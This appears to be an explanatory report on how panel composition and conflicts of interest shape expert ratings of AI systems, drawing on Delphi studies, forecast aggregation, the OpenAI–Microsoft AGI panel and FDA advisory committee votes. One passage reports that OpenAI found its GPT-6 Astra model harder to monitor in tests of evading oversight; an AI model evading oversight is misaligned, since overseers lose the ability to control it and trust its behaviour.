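# Conflicts of interest and panel composition in expert ratings of AI systems

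## How panels come to rate AI systems

Expert rating of AI systems means asking people, usually in groups, to judge what an AI system can do, how dangerous it is, or how soon either will change. Governments, AI companies and journalists rely on these judgements. In this report, a panel is any group of raters whose ratings are combined or reported together. It may consist of survey respondents who never meet, a committee that meets in person, a team that attacks a chatbot to find its weaknesses, or a set of AI models acting as judges.

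The rating a panel gives an AI system depends on the panel's composition, meaning the mix of people on it, and may also depend on their conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a circumstance, such as a salary from the company under review, that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a judgement. A member with a conflict of interest may still judge fairly.

### Why anyone asks people

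Developers test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. For a narrow question, such as whether a model can solve certain programming problems, the score is more or less the answer. Danger is harder to measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a capability as a source of risk, not as a risk in itself. A model that writes good malware does harm only if an attacker uses it against a target whose defences then fail. A benchmark can measure how well the model writes malware, but someone has to estimate the later steps.

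Records of past incidents provide limited data on AI risks. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, and the catastrophes that worry people most have not happened, so analysts can't count how often they occur. Nobody can check a model of AI-assisted pandemics against past cases, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Analysts therefore turn to elicitation, a planned procedure for getting estimates from experts, usually as probabilities. Jackson and colleagues see this partly as compensation for weak evaluations, and they warn that relying heavily on it shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement. Elicitation also still requires data, because experts struggle to give informed answers without test results or incidents to calibrate on.

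Measurements also need interpreting. If a model does well on questions about pathogens, someone has to judge whether the test measures the ability to make a biological weapon or just a good knowledge of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, gives this as an example of a question on which a developer might want an outside opinion.

In *The Delphi Method* (1969), RAND researcher Norman Dalkey sorted the material that reaches decision-makers into knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, speculation, which has little or none, and a broad middle category he called opinion. Opinion has some basis, but anyone who relies on it must accept a reasonable probability that it is false. Most panel ratings of AI risk are opinion in this sense, and some estimates about distant or unprecedented events are probably closer to speculation.

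### The kinds of panel

The simplest kind of panel is a one-off survey of researchers. The organisers write to many people, often those who have recently published at the main AI conferences, and ask each for a probability or a date. In a 2023 survey, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review. Language models drafted most of that review, and staff checked it. Policy analysts and journalists quote such figures as the view of the field. The respondents know the technology at first hand, but Sarma and colleagues point out that none of them has a track record of predicting this particular outcome.

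A standing forecasting panel questions the same people repeatedly so that its organisers can track how their views change. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, polls experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments), and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives many results as median probabilities and years. Open platforms such as Metaculus collect forecasts in a similar way from anyone who signs up. Policymakers are the intended readers, though Sarma and colleagues observe that they have tended to underuse forecasts. An official can't tell from a forecast that an event has a 20% chance whether a given policy would lower that to 10%.

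Delphi studies also question the same people more than once, but within a single exercise, so that each member can see the others' answers and reconsider. RAND developed the method in the 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave its aim as the most reliable consensus of opinion that a group of experts could provide.

1. The organiser sends every member the same questionnaire. Members answer separately, and nobody learns who gave which answer.
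2. The organiser summarises the answers, typically as the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the middle half), and sends the summary back, sometimes with members' anonymous reasons.
3. Members answer again. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described, there are four questionnaires, and anyone outside the middle half is invited to defend the answer or rethink it.
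4. After the last round the organiser computes a statistic, often the median, and that is the group's answer. Nobody has to agree with it.

Each part of the design addresses a fault that Dalkey saw in meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of the most talkative member, who is seldom the most knowledgeable. Controlled feedback removes talk that serves personal or group interests and is irrelevant to the problem. Combining members' answers statistically reduces the pressure to conform, because a dissenter's answer still counts in the final result.

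RAND tested the Delphi method in 1968, mostly with students, who estimated almanac facts such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Opinions converged, and Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, noted that most of this happened between the first and second rounds. Accuracy improved more often than not, but only slightly. Close agreement in a Delphi panel is therefore stronger evidence that its members' opinions converged than that they became more accurate. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, judged the conventional technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, but it remains popular. In AI, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took 272 experts through three rounds to estimate the probabilities of harm at several levels of severity, for governments and companies that must decide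 which risks to tackle first.

Red teams and human raters assess the system itself. A red team tries to make it misbehave, for instance by getting past its safeguards with tricks a criminal might use. The team then gives the developer a list of faults, which the developer uses to fix the system or decide whether to release it. Human raters score ordinary outputs or choose the better of two. Their choices produce a score or a ranking, as on the public site Arena, where visitors compare the answers of competing models. Developers use these ratings in both training and testing, and prospective customers look at the rankings. AI models now do much of this rating too.

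Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test or audit its systems, and their findings are closer to a verdict. The Frontier Model Forum divides their work by purpose. An evaluator may check the developer's own assessment, by re-running tests or by asking whether the evidence supports the safety claim. It may use its own methods to test whether the developer's conclusion holds. Or it may supply expertise that the developer lacks, in which case it may give no independent verdict. The developer is the first to use the results, and regulators and the public see what is published. Some evaluators take money from the companies whose systems they rate, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.

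Official advisory bodies write for governments. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses the evidence in writing without giving a single overall score. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and needed two updates that year because capabilities were advancing too quickly for an annual schedule. Older advisory bodies often vote as well, and their votes are a form of panel rating. The best-known examples are the committees of outside specialists that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. Governments also employ technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models directly. Their work resembles that of third-party evaluators, except that they work for the government.

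### Combining the answers

A panel that produces numerical estimates needs a rule for combining them into one. Three rules are common. The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. The median is the middle estimate when they are sorted. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability $p$ to odds, $p/(1-p)$, takes the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ odds, and converts the result, $O$, back to a probability, $O/(1+O)$.

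If five people estimate the chance of some AI accident at 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 10%, the mean is 5.8% and the median is 5%. The third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are about 0.0204, 0.0417, 0.0526, 0.0870 and 0.1111. The result is 0.0534, or a probability of 5.1%. The three rules give similar results here, but they can differ more when one member holds an extreme view.

| Five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
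|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 10% | 5.8% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, **80%** | 19.8% | 5% | 9.8% |
| **0.0001%**, 4%, 5%, 8%, 10% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.7% |

One alarmed member more than triples the mean but doesn't change the median. The odds average is between the two. But a very low estimate can distort the odds average. In the last row, a member who says one in a million barely changes the mean but lowers the odds average by a factor of seven.

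Professionals who combine forecasts disagree about which behaviour is right. The mean loses nearly all of the one-in-a-million member's knowledge if that member knows something, while the odds average can be moved without limit if the member is careless. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this second objection and adds a logical one. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The odds average is then 32.5% for each event, so the total is less than 100%. Commenters on the essay replied that both the median and the odds average had beaten the mean on settled Metaculus questions. That seems a good reason to distrust the mean on ordinary forecasting questions, but a weaker one for AI catastrophes, where there are no settled questions on which to test any rule.

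Dalkey offered two modest guarantees about a group's estimates. The median is at least as close to the true value as the estimates of half the members, and the error of the mean is never larger than the members' average error. Both guarantees are relative to the members' own estimates, so neither helps if all the members are wrong in the same direction.

Published panels don't all combine their experts' ratings in the same way. Saeri and colleagues report means, and their experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe, where the mean and median can differ. A panel with the opinions in the second row of the table could honestly report a risk of 5% or 20%, depending on which of the two it used.

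### Four routes from membership to result

A panel's make-up would matter less if its members were drawn at random from one large pool of experts, because two panels of decent size would then give similar answers. In Dalkey's data, agreement between randomly drawn groups rose steadily with their size. But Dalkey remarked that small advisory groups are probably never chosen at random. He also found that group errors were larger than chance alone would produce, so the members must have shared some bias, which adding more people of the same sort would not remove. Membership can change a panel's answer in four ways.

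A panel's rating can depend on who is chosen, even if no expert changes their mind. Suppose the experts on some question fall into two camps, one that puts a risk at 5% and one that puts it at 20%. A panel with six members from the first camp and four from the second has a mean of 11% and a median of 5%. If two members from the first camp are replaced by two from the second, the mean rises to 14% and the median to 20%. This is a composition effect. The median is resistant to a single extreme member, but here it is much more sensitive than the mean. Organisers affect a panel's composition by deciding whom to invite, and the people they invite affect it by deciding whether to reply.

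Panel members may have a stake in the rating. A member may hold shares in the company under review, hope for its next contract, or work for an organisation whose funding depends on public concern about AI. A member who has argued for years that a danger is real, or that it is imaginary, also has a reputation to protect. Unlike a composition effect, a stake can change an individual's judgement, so the same person might have given a different number without it.

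People who have just seen a figure tend to give estimates closer to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The figure may appear in the wording of the question, in an example that explains the scale, or in the results of an earlier survey. Anchoring also depends on who is on the panel, because panels differ in what their members have already read. Members who all follow the same forecasts arrive with the same anchor.

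In a meeting, panel members may defer to the most senior person or to the majority without weighing the reasons. Members who never meet can also defer in this way if they trained together or take their opinions from the same few authorities, so fifty answers may reflect far fewer than fifty independent judgments.

In practice the routes overlap. In a Delphi study with the panel of six and four, the first round of feedback shows everyone a median of 5%. Some of the four who believed 20% then lower their estimates, either because they take the figure as a hint or because they assume the majority knows something. By the final round the panel is close to unanimous, and a reader of the results would have trouble telling that the agreement began with the choice of whom to invite.

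## What counts as a conflict of interest

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The political theorist Dennis Thompson published it in 1993, and a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adapted it in 2009. The committee's version, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, has three parts: a primary interest, a secondary interest, and a risk that the secondary interest will have too much influence on professional judgement about the primary one.

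The primary interest is the purpose of the job. A doctor's primary interest is the welfare of patients, and an AI rater's is getting the rating right. Secondary interests are other things the person might gain or protect, such as money, promotion, recognition or a favour for a friend. Most are legitimate, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest.

Officials worried about conflicts of interest long before anyone defined them. *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions* recounts that in the seventeenth century Jean-Baptiste Colbert, a minister of Louis XIV, barred clergymen and members of parliament from any activity in the water and forest jurisdictions, even if they had never sold timber.

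Definitions differ on whether the influence has to happen. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* quotes Thompson's description of conditions in which judgement "tends to be unduly influenced". Boyd and Bero (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, wrote that a conflict exists when secondary interests "interfere with or influence" judgements. Anyone who relied on that wording would have to prove the influence in each case. The committee's wording requires only a risk of influence, which is more practical because outsiders can see a salary or a shareholding but not a motive.

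### Conflict without bias, and bias without conflict

Suppose a company's employee and an independent researcher each estimate the chance that the company's new model could break into a well-defended network. Both read the same test results and answer 30% for the same reasons. Only the employee has a conflict of interest. If the researcher had instead relied on a report about last year's weaker model, their estimate would probably be too low, but not because of a secondary interest.

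People with a conflict of interest often ask to be judged by their record or by the decision itself, not by their finances. The National Academies reject both requests. Inquiring into motives would be intrusive and would seldom settle anything, because a professional judgement involves many small choices. Most people who rely on a decision can't assess it, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophes are especially hard to assess because there are no past cases to check them against.

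Boyd and Bero report that investigators recognise the risks of conflicts of interest in general but not in their own case, so an investigator's sincere denial is weak evidence that no conflict exists.

How often a conflict produces bias varies with the setting. For medical guidelines, *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review that found favourable recommendations 1.26 times as likely where there were conflicts, though the 95% confidence interval (0.93 to 1.69) includes no effect. Drug advisory committees offer a more direct test, because researchers can match members' votes to their finances.

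### Money, loyalty, careers and convictions

Financial ties include salaries, shares, fees and grants. The National Academies explain that these ties attract most of the rules because money is easier to measure, and therefore easier to regulate fairly, not because it corrupts people more than anything else does.

Institutional loyalty is the wish to see one's own organisation do well. It overlaps with financial interest when the organisation gains financially. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, has a separate category for payments that benefit a department someone manages but that they do not personally receive.

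Career prospects are harder to record because an academic who hopes for a job at a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable general-purpose models) has no tie to declare yet. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* uses a definition that covers this case because it includes any "past, current, or expected interest".

Intellectual commitment is a non-financial stake in a view one has defended. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* gives the example of a guideline panellist who must assess their own study. The AI equivalent would be a researcher who designs a benchmark and then sits on the panel that decides whether it measures danger.

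Conflicts of interest are easy to confuse with conflicts of obligation and conflicts of commitment. An evaluator who has promised confidentiality and then finds a dangerous flaw must choose between keeping the promise and warning the public. The National Academies call this a conflict of obligation, because the evaluator has a duty to do both. A professor who neglects students to advise a start-up has a conflict of commitment, because the outside work takes time and attention rather than impairing the professor's judgement.

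### Hard cases

The National Academies judge the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how serious the harm could be. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, when the relationship is long or close, and when the person has a lot of discretion. Harm is more serious when the primary interest is very important, when the decision affects many people, and when nobody reviews it.

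An employee with shares in the company under review has an obvious conflict. The shares may be worth several years' pay, and the employee also depends on the company for salary and promotion. This matters little if the employee is one of 2,000 survey respondents, since one response can hardly move the median, but the conflict is serious if the employee is one of five people deciding whether a model is safe to release.

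An employee who leaves the company with vested shares, which they have earned the right to keep, still has a conflict of interest. A list of panel members might show only this person's new university, while much of their savings still depends on the company's value. The World Health Organization's declaration form, as Boyd and Bero describe it, explicitly covers shares. Selling the shares removes the financial stake, but old friendships and grudges may remain. Time limits are a crude way to deal with past ties. NICE, for example, counts personal payments from the last 12 months, so a salary that stopped 13 months ago would not be declared.

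Computing credits are vouchers for time on a cloud provider's machines, and some academics couldn't study large models without them. The academics receive no money personally. The National Academies treat support for an institution as less worrying than personal income, but long-term support as more worrying than a single grant, so credits that a company renews every year create more risk than a one-off gift. NICE's category for benefits to a department covers the professor who runs the laboratory, but it doesn't seem to cover a doctoral student who has no managerial role and whose thesis may depend on the next renewal.

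An evaluator funded by donors worried about catastrophe has no commercial reason to please an AI company, but it may have a reason to find danger. If its tests keep finding nothing, the donors may decide that their money would do more good elsewhere, and the staff would lose their jobs. The staff's interest in finding danger is therefore partly financial, even though the donors' motive is moral. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recognise a cruder form of this incentive when they propose that evaluators earn nothing extra for finding more failures. The conflict is milder if the donors would be just as willing to fund an evaluator that finds no danger, and their past grants may show whether they would.

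### The panel that was going to verify AGI

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let a panel of experts decide whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a decision with a great deal of money at stake. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement back to 2019, when OpenAI decided to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, which meant someone had to decide when AGI had arrived. According to press reports that Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits that OpenAI owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

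The 2025 agreement required an "independent expert panel" to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which could previously make that decision alone. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced, the revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Verification would therefore have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. For every dollar of revenue share that stopped, Microsoft would have regained perhaps 27 cents through the value of its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI.

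This doesn't mean that the panel itself would have had a conflict. Arbitrators often rule between parties with opposite stakes, and each party has good reason to veto the other's friends. Whether the panel had a conflict depends on whether its members would have held shares in either company, taken fees from it or hoped to work for it. The announcement left that open, because it didn't name the members or say who would choose or pay them. It also didn't define AGI, so the panel might have had enormous discretion. The Decoder recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

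The two companies have since changed the deal. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published in April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention a panel, and both Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

About four months later, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He left others to decide for themselves whether AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman specified no definition, test or threshold. His claim no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft, but the contract also no longer provided for a panel to check it.

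### Whether convictions are conflicts

A panel organiser may have to decide whether a critic's known scepticism about AI is a conflict of interest when the critic has no financial interest. A Scottish judge faced a similar question in 2005, in a lifelong smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco. The company had paid its expert witnesses well, while the plaintiff's experts worked for nothing. The judge thought the unpaid experts were more biased because they had dedicated their careers to their research. Bero and Grundy (2016) open *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* with this case and think the judge had it backwards.

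The argument on the judge's side is stronger than it may sound. It runs as follows.

1. A conflict of interest is a risk of distorted judgement, and nobody has to profit from the distortion. *Beyond Money* makes this point about doctors whose moral views affect their treatment of patients, sometimes at a cost to themselves.
2. The standard definition already allows for secondary interests other than money, including recognition and professional advancement.
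3. People who have publicly defended a view stand to lose recognition, and perhaps funding, if it turns out to be wrong. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* quotes a warning that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory will probably resist learning that their whole field is empty.
4. This pull can be as strong as the pull of money. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, cite the view that status and reputation may be the more powerful motives.
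5. Fair rules treat similar risks alike.

It follows that panels should treat intellectual commitments as conflicts, which members must declare and which may sometimes disqualify them.

Bero and Grundy don't deny that convictions shape judgement, but they object to counting them as conflicts of interest. All researchers have training, beliefs and favourite theories, so a definition that includes these things applies to everyone and draws attention away from money. Recusal, or withdrawal from a judgement because of a conflict, makes sense when someone without the interest can take over. If a sceptic withdraws, the replacement will have convictions too, and the organiser may not know what they are.

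Bero and Grundy instead offer three rules of thumb for identifying a conflict of interest: a person can, at least in theory, get rid of it; it biases judgement in a consistent direction; and its influence can spread well beyond one individual. The table applies these rules to four of the cases above.

| Interest | Can the person give it up? | Is the pull predictable? | Does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
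| Shares in the company | Yes, by selling | Yes, on a given question | Yes, many colleagues hold them |
| Donated computing credits | Yes, at a cost to the research | Yes, towards the company | Yes, if the company supports many laboratories |
| Money from worried donors | Yes, with other funding | Yes, towards finding danger | Yes, if a few donors support many evaluators |
| Known scepticism | No | For one critic, yes; for researchers in general, no | Seldom |

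On these rules, donor money belongs with company money and not with convictions, even though convictions are the reason the donors give it.

Experience at the US Food and Drug Administration supports Bero and Grundy's worry about exclusion. In *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?*, Lenzer (2016) reported that the agency had rejected advisers who had raised safety concerns about drugs and devices, but couldn't name one it had recused for enthusiasm. Bero and Grundy add that every recusal for an "intellectual conflict" in that analysis led to a decision in industry's favour. This suggests that officials notice a sceptic's opinions more readily than an enthusiast's, a mistake that a panel rating AI systems could easily repeat. It doesn't prove that the missing advisers would have changed the decisions.

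The rule about giving up an interest is the weakest of the three, because it concerns the remedy rather than the risk. A conviction may distort a rating even if its holder can't give it up. The rule about direction also works better for researchers as a class than for individuals, since anyone who has read a known sceptic's essays can guess which way that person will lean. But Bero and Grundy seem right about the remedy. An organiser can seat people with opposing convictions on the same panel, so conviction is mostly a problem of panel composition. When members would have to judge their own study, however, recusal from that item does help, because the replacement didn't write it.

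NICE's rules are stricter. They count a public statement of clear opinion as an interest if others could reasonably think it would prejudice an objective reading of the evidence. This could easily apply to the sceptic.

### Ideology, and interests that pull both ways

Balancing convictions works only if people with opposing convictions are available. Kalkar and colleagues doubt that the young field of AI evaluation will achieve this balance. They say that disclosure and recusal can manage evaluators' financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. They warn of "ideological capture" and complain in particular that plans for independent evaluation concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms.

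An evaluator who sincerely believes that catastrophe is the main danger could test only for catastrophe and give a lopsided picture, even if they report every result accurately. An evaluator who believes the opposite could also skew the picture through their choice of tests, and a disclosure form that covers only payments would not identify either bias.

Kalkar and colleagues do not measure how common this is, and they list it as a subject for further research. They also have commitments of their own, since two of the four organised a project for testing AI in real-world use that the paper presents as a step in the right direction. They disclose the connection in a footnote, and it does not weaken their argument.

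A financial interest in an AI company can bias an expert's ratings in more than one direction. A company gains when customers and investors think its models are powerful and when regulators think they are safe, so an employee with shares has a reason to overstate capability and to understate risk. These incentives can conflict, because the same fact sometimes shows both capability and risk. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI had announced Astra as its first model to reach its "critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A regulator would take this as a warning, while a customer who wants to test their own defences might take it as a reason to buy.

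OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which is difficult to explain as salesmanship. So readers can't tell from a shareholding alone which way a rating will lean. A shareholder has a reason to answer high when asked whether a model can do an engineer's job, but a reason to play down the danger when asked whether the government should delay the model's release. When asked how dangerous the model's hacking skills are, the shareholder has reasons to answer both high and low, and a reader can't correct for that by adding or subtracting a few points.

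## Financial ties and votes on drug advisory committees

The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a good place to look for the effect of money on expert judgement, because it is usually clear which way a financial tie should sway a member's vote. A company that has applied to sell a drug wants the committee to vote yes, whereas the direction of influence is often unclear when experts rate an AI system. The FDA committees are also the best documented. They meet in public, and transcripts name the members. An official reads out the members' relevant financial interests at the start, and many meetings end in a recorded yes-or-no vote, so a patient reader can compare the ties with the votes.

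The agency screens members for financial conflicts before meetings, excludes a few and lets others serve under a waiver, so researchers can study only the ties that the agency allowed.

### Four studies of the votes

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie. Seventy-six meetings had a usable vote on a particular drug. For each of these, the researchers divided the share of tied members who backed the drug by the share of untied members who did, then pooled the ratios. Comparing people within the same meeting is sensible because they have all seen the same evidence, so tied members who vote for an obviously good drug don't look biased if everyone else votes for it too.

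Members with ties of any kind were 10% more likely than untied members to vote for the drug (pooled ratio 1.10). If 60% of untied members voted for a drug, about 66% of tied members would. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than untied members to back the drug, against their apparent interest. Members with ties to the sponsor (the company whose drug is under review) appeared, if anything, less likely to back it. But only 11 meetings with sponsor ties remained after excluding unanimous votes, which can't show a difference between members, so the sponsor result could easily be due to chance. Lurie and colleagues also wondered whether a tie to any company is just a sign that a member thinks well of the industry.

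The FDA read the same numbers as a sign that members vote against their financial interests, and hired a consultancy to extend the study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added later years and the committees on devices and biological products, for a total of 172 meetings. The pattern was the same but weaker, and neither ratio was clearly different from 1. A simulation found that members with competitor ties cast more favourable votes than chance would explain, 95 against an expected 82.5. Ackerley and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that members voted for their own interests. But their method treated a small speaking fee and a large research contract alike, and it counted a member with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor in both categories.

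Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, separated those members out. She used a regression on 15,739 votes, cast by 1,379 members at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011, to estimate how the odds of voting for the sponsor varied with each kind of tie. Compared with members who had no ties, those with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds.

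The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gave the results as probabilities. Members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for members with ties only to the sponsor and 84% for members of the sponsor's advisory boards. The odds ratio of five for advisory board members therefore doesn't mean that they were five times as likely to vote yes.

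Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug…*, found no association between financial ties and votes on a single committee from 1998 to 2018. Members with ties to the sponsor cast only 33 of the 476 votes, all before 2006, so the later years added only comparison votes from members without such ties. The resulting estimate is compatible with no effect, with Pham-Kanter's effect, and with more than a doubling of the odds.

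In the table, a figure above 1 means members with the tie were more likely to back the drug. The first two rows are ratios of probabilities and the last two are ratios of odds, which look larger for the same difference in voting. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Years | Meetings | Ties to the sponsor | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 2001–2004 | 76 | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | Competitor: 1.20 (1.12–1.28) |
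| Ackerley and colleagues | 2001–2008 | 172 | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) | Competitor: 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| Pham-Kanter | 1997–2011 | 379 | Sponsor only: 1.49 (p = 0.03) | Sponsor and competitors: 1.16 (p = 0.48) |
| Khan and colleagues | 1998–2018 | 34 | 1.18 (0.56–2.39) | Competitor: 0.94 (0.47–1.91) |

The four studies aren't independent, because Ackerley and colleagues reused 74 of Lurie's meetings and Pham-Kanter's period covers the same years. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. Among members paid only by the sponsor, a modest tilt in its favor still seems more likely than none. Pham-Kanter's data set is by far the largest of the four, and her 63% against 52% is a ratio of about 1.2, which falls within both Lurie's and Khan's intervals. It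 lies just outside Ackerley's interval, but Ackerley's category includes people with ties to both sides.

### One client or several

Pham-Kanter found that committee members with several industry clients voted less favourably than members with one, which suggests that industry money doesn't simply make experts grateful to industry. One possible reason is that approval helps the sponsor and may hurt its rival, so a member with a stake in both has less to gain either way. Another is that a member with several clients depends less on each of them. According to the journal's press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, members who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties. Neither explanation accounts for this very well, because both predict a weaker bias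 towards the sponsor rather than a bias against it.

Chance could easily produce the difference between 1.49 and 1.16. Only one of the two estimates is statistically significant, but the published p-values imply a gap between them of roughly 0.9 standard errors. The evidence for treating exclusive ties as different comes mostly from the advisory boards, where the effect is large.

### A biased vote and a changed outcome

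A financial tie can predict a member's vote without changing the committee's decision. Suppose twelve members vote on a drug and four of them have ties to the sponsor. All four vote yes, as do six of the other eight. Support is 100% among the tied members and 75% among the untied members, a ratio of 1.33, which is a bigger gap than Lurie found. The drug wins 10 to 2, and it would still have won 6 to 2 without the tied members.

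Now suppose the drug is weaker and the eight members without financial ties vote three to five against it. If the four members with ties all vote yes, it passes 7 to 5. Without them it fails. Members with ties can change a rejection to an approval only if their margin in favor is larger than the margin against among everyone else. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13% of members had a tie. On a committee of twelve that is one or two people, who can change the result only when the others are almost evenly divided.

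Lurie and colleagues blurred the two questions when they described their 1.10 as a 10% greater likelihood "that the meeting would favor the index drug", because the figure compares members, not meetings. When they excluded the votes of members with financial ties, no meeting's outcome changed. In a larger sample, Ackerley and colleagues found seven changes in 139 meetings. Four decisions became tied votes, two tied votes became decisions, and only one outcome went from yes to no. In that 2007 meeting, members had voted 9 to 6 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, would exceed its risks in young children.

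Both studies also reported that removing tied members usually made the margin less favourable to the product. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because removing two tied members from a 12–0 vote shrinks the margin from 12 to 10 even though nobody on the committee disagreed. When Ackerley and colleagues excluded unanimous votes, removing members with sponsor ties made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

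Members with financial ties can still decide a close vote. In February 2005, 32 advisers considered three painkillers and agreed that all three carried cardiovascular risks. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* reported that ten of the advisers had recently consulted for companies that made such drugs. The panel voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on the market and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. The ten voted 9 to 1 in favor of each drug. Without them, Bextra would have lost 12 to 8 and Vioxx 14 to 8. The third drug, Celebrex, won 31 to 1 and would have passed without their votes. Lurie's sample doesn't include this meeting, which took place after the study period and which the FDA classed as a general discussion. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reported that, in a more recent review of six uses of cancer drugs, one of the six outcomes depended on members with waivers. Reporters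 had good reason to look closely at both meetings, so neither shows how often members with ties decide a vote.

Subtracting the votes of members with financial ties is also an incomplete test, because those members speak in the discussion and may influence how their colleagues vote.

A committee's vote is only advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's actions by late 2022 and found that they matched in 262 cases (88%). The agency had approved 97% of the new drugs that received a favourable vote. It had also approved a third of those that received an unfavourable one, often years later, when new evidence may have emerged. Conversely, the FDA asked the maker of Bextra to withdraw the drug about two months after the panel had voted to keep it, as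 The Scientist's *Conflicts of interest at Federal agencies* notes.

An 88% match between committee votes and FDA decisions doesn't show how much influence the committees have. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may find its advisers persuasive, that advisers may be good at predicting what it was going to do anyway, or that the agency may organise committees to favour the decision it wants. In that last case, the choice of members would matter a great deal, because the agency would be using it to shape the vote in advance.

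### Hired because they agree

A company setting up an advisory board for a new drug will naturally approach specialists who find the drug promising, and those specialists would probably have voted for it without the fee. This selection could explain most of the 84% figure for advisory boards. Pham-Kanter's other finding rules out only part of this explanation. A general fondness for industry should also appear in the votes of members with many clients, and it doesn't, but enthusiasm for one company's product would produce the pattern she found. A stronger test would compare the same member's votes before and after the tie began.

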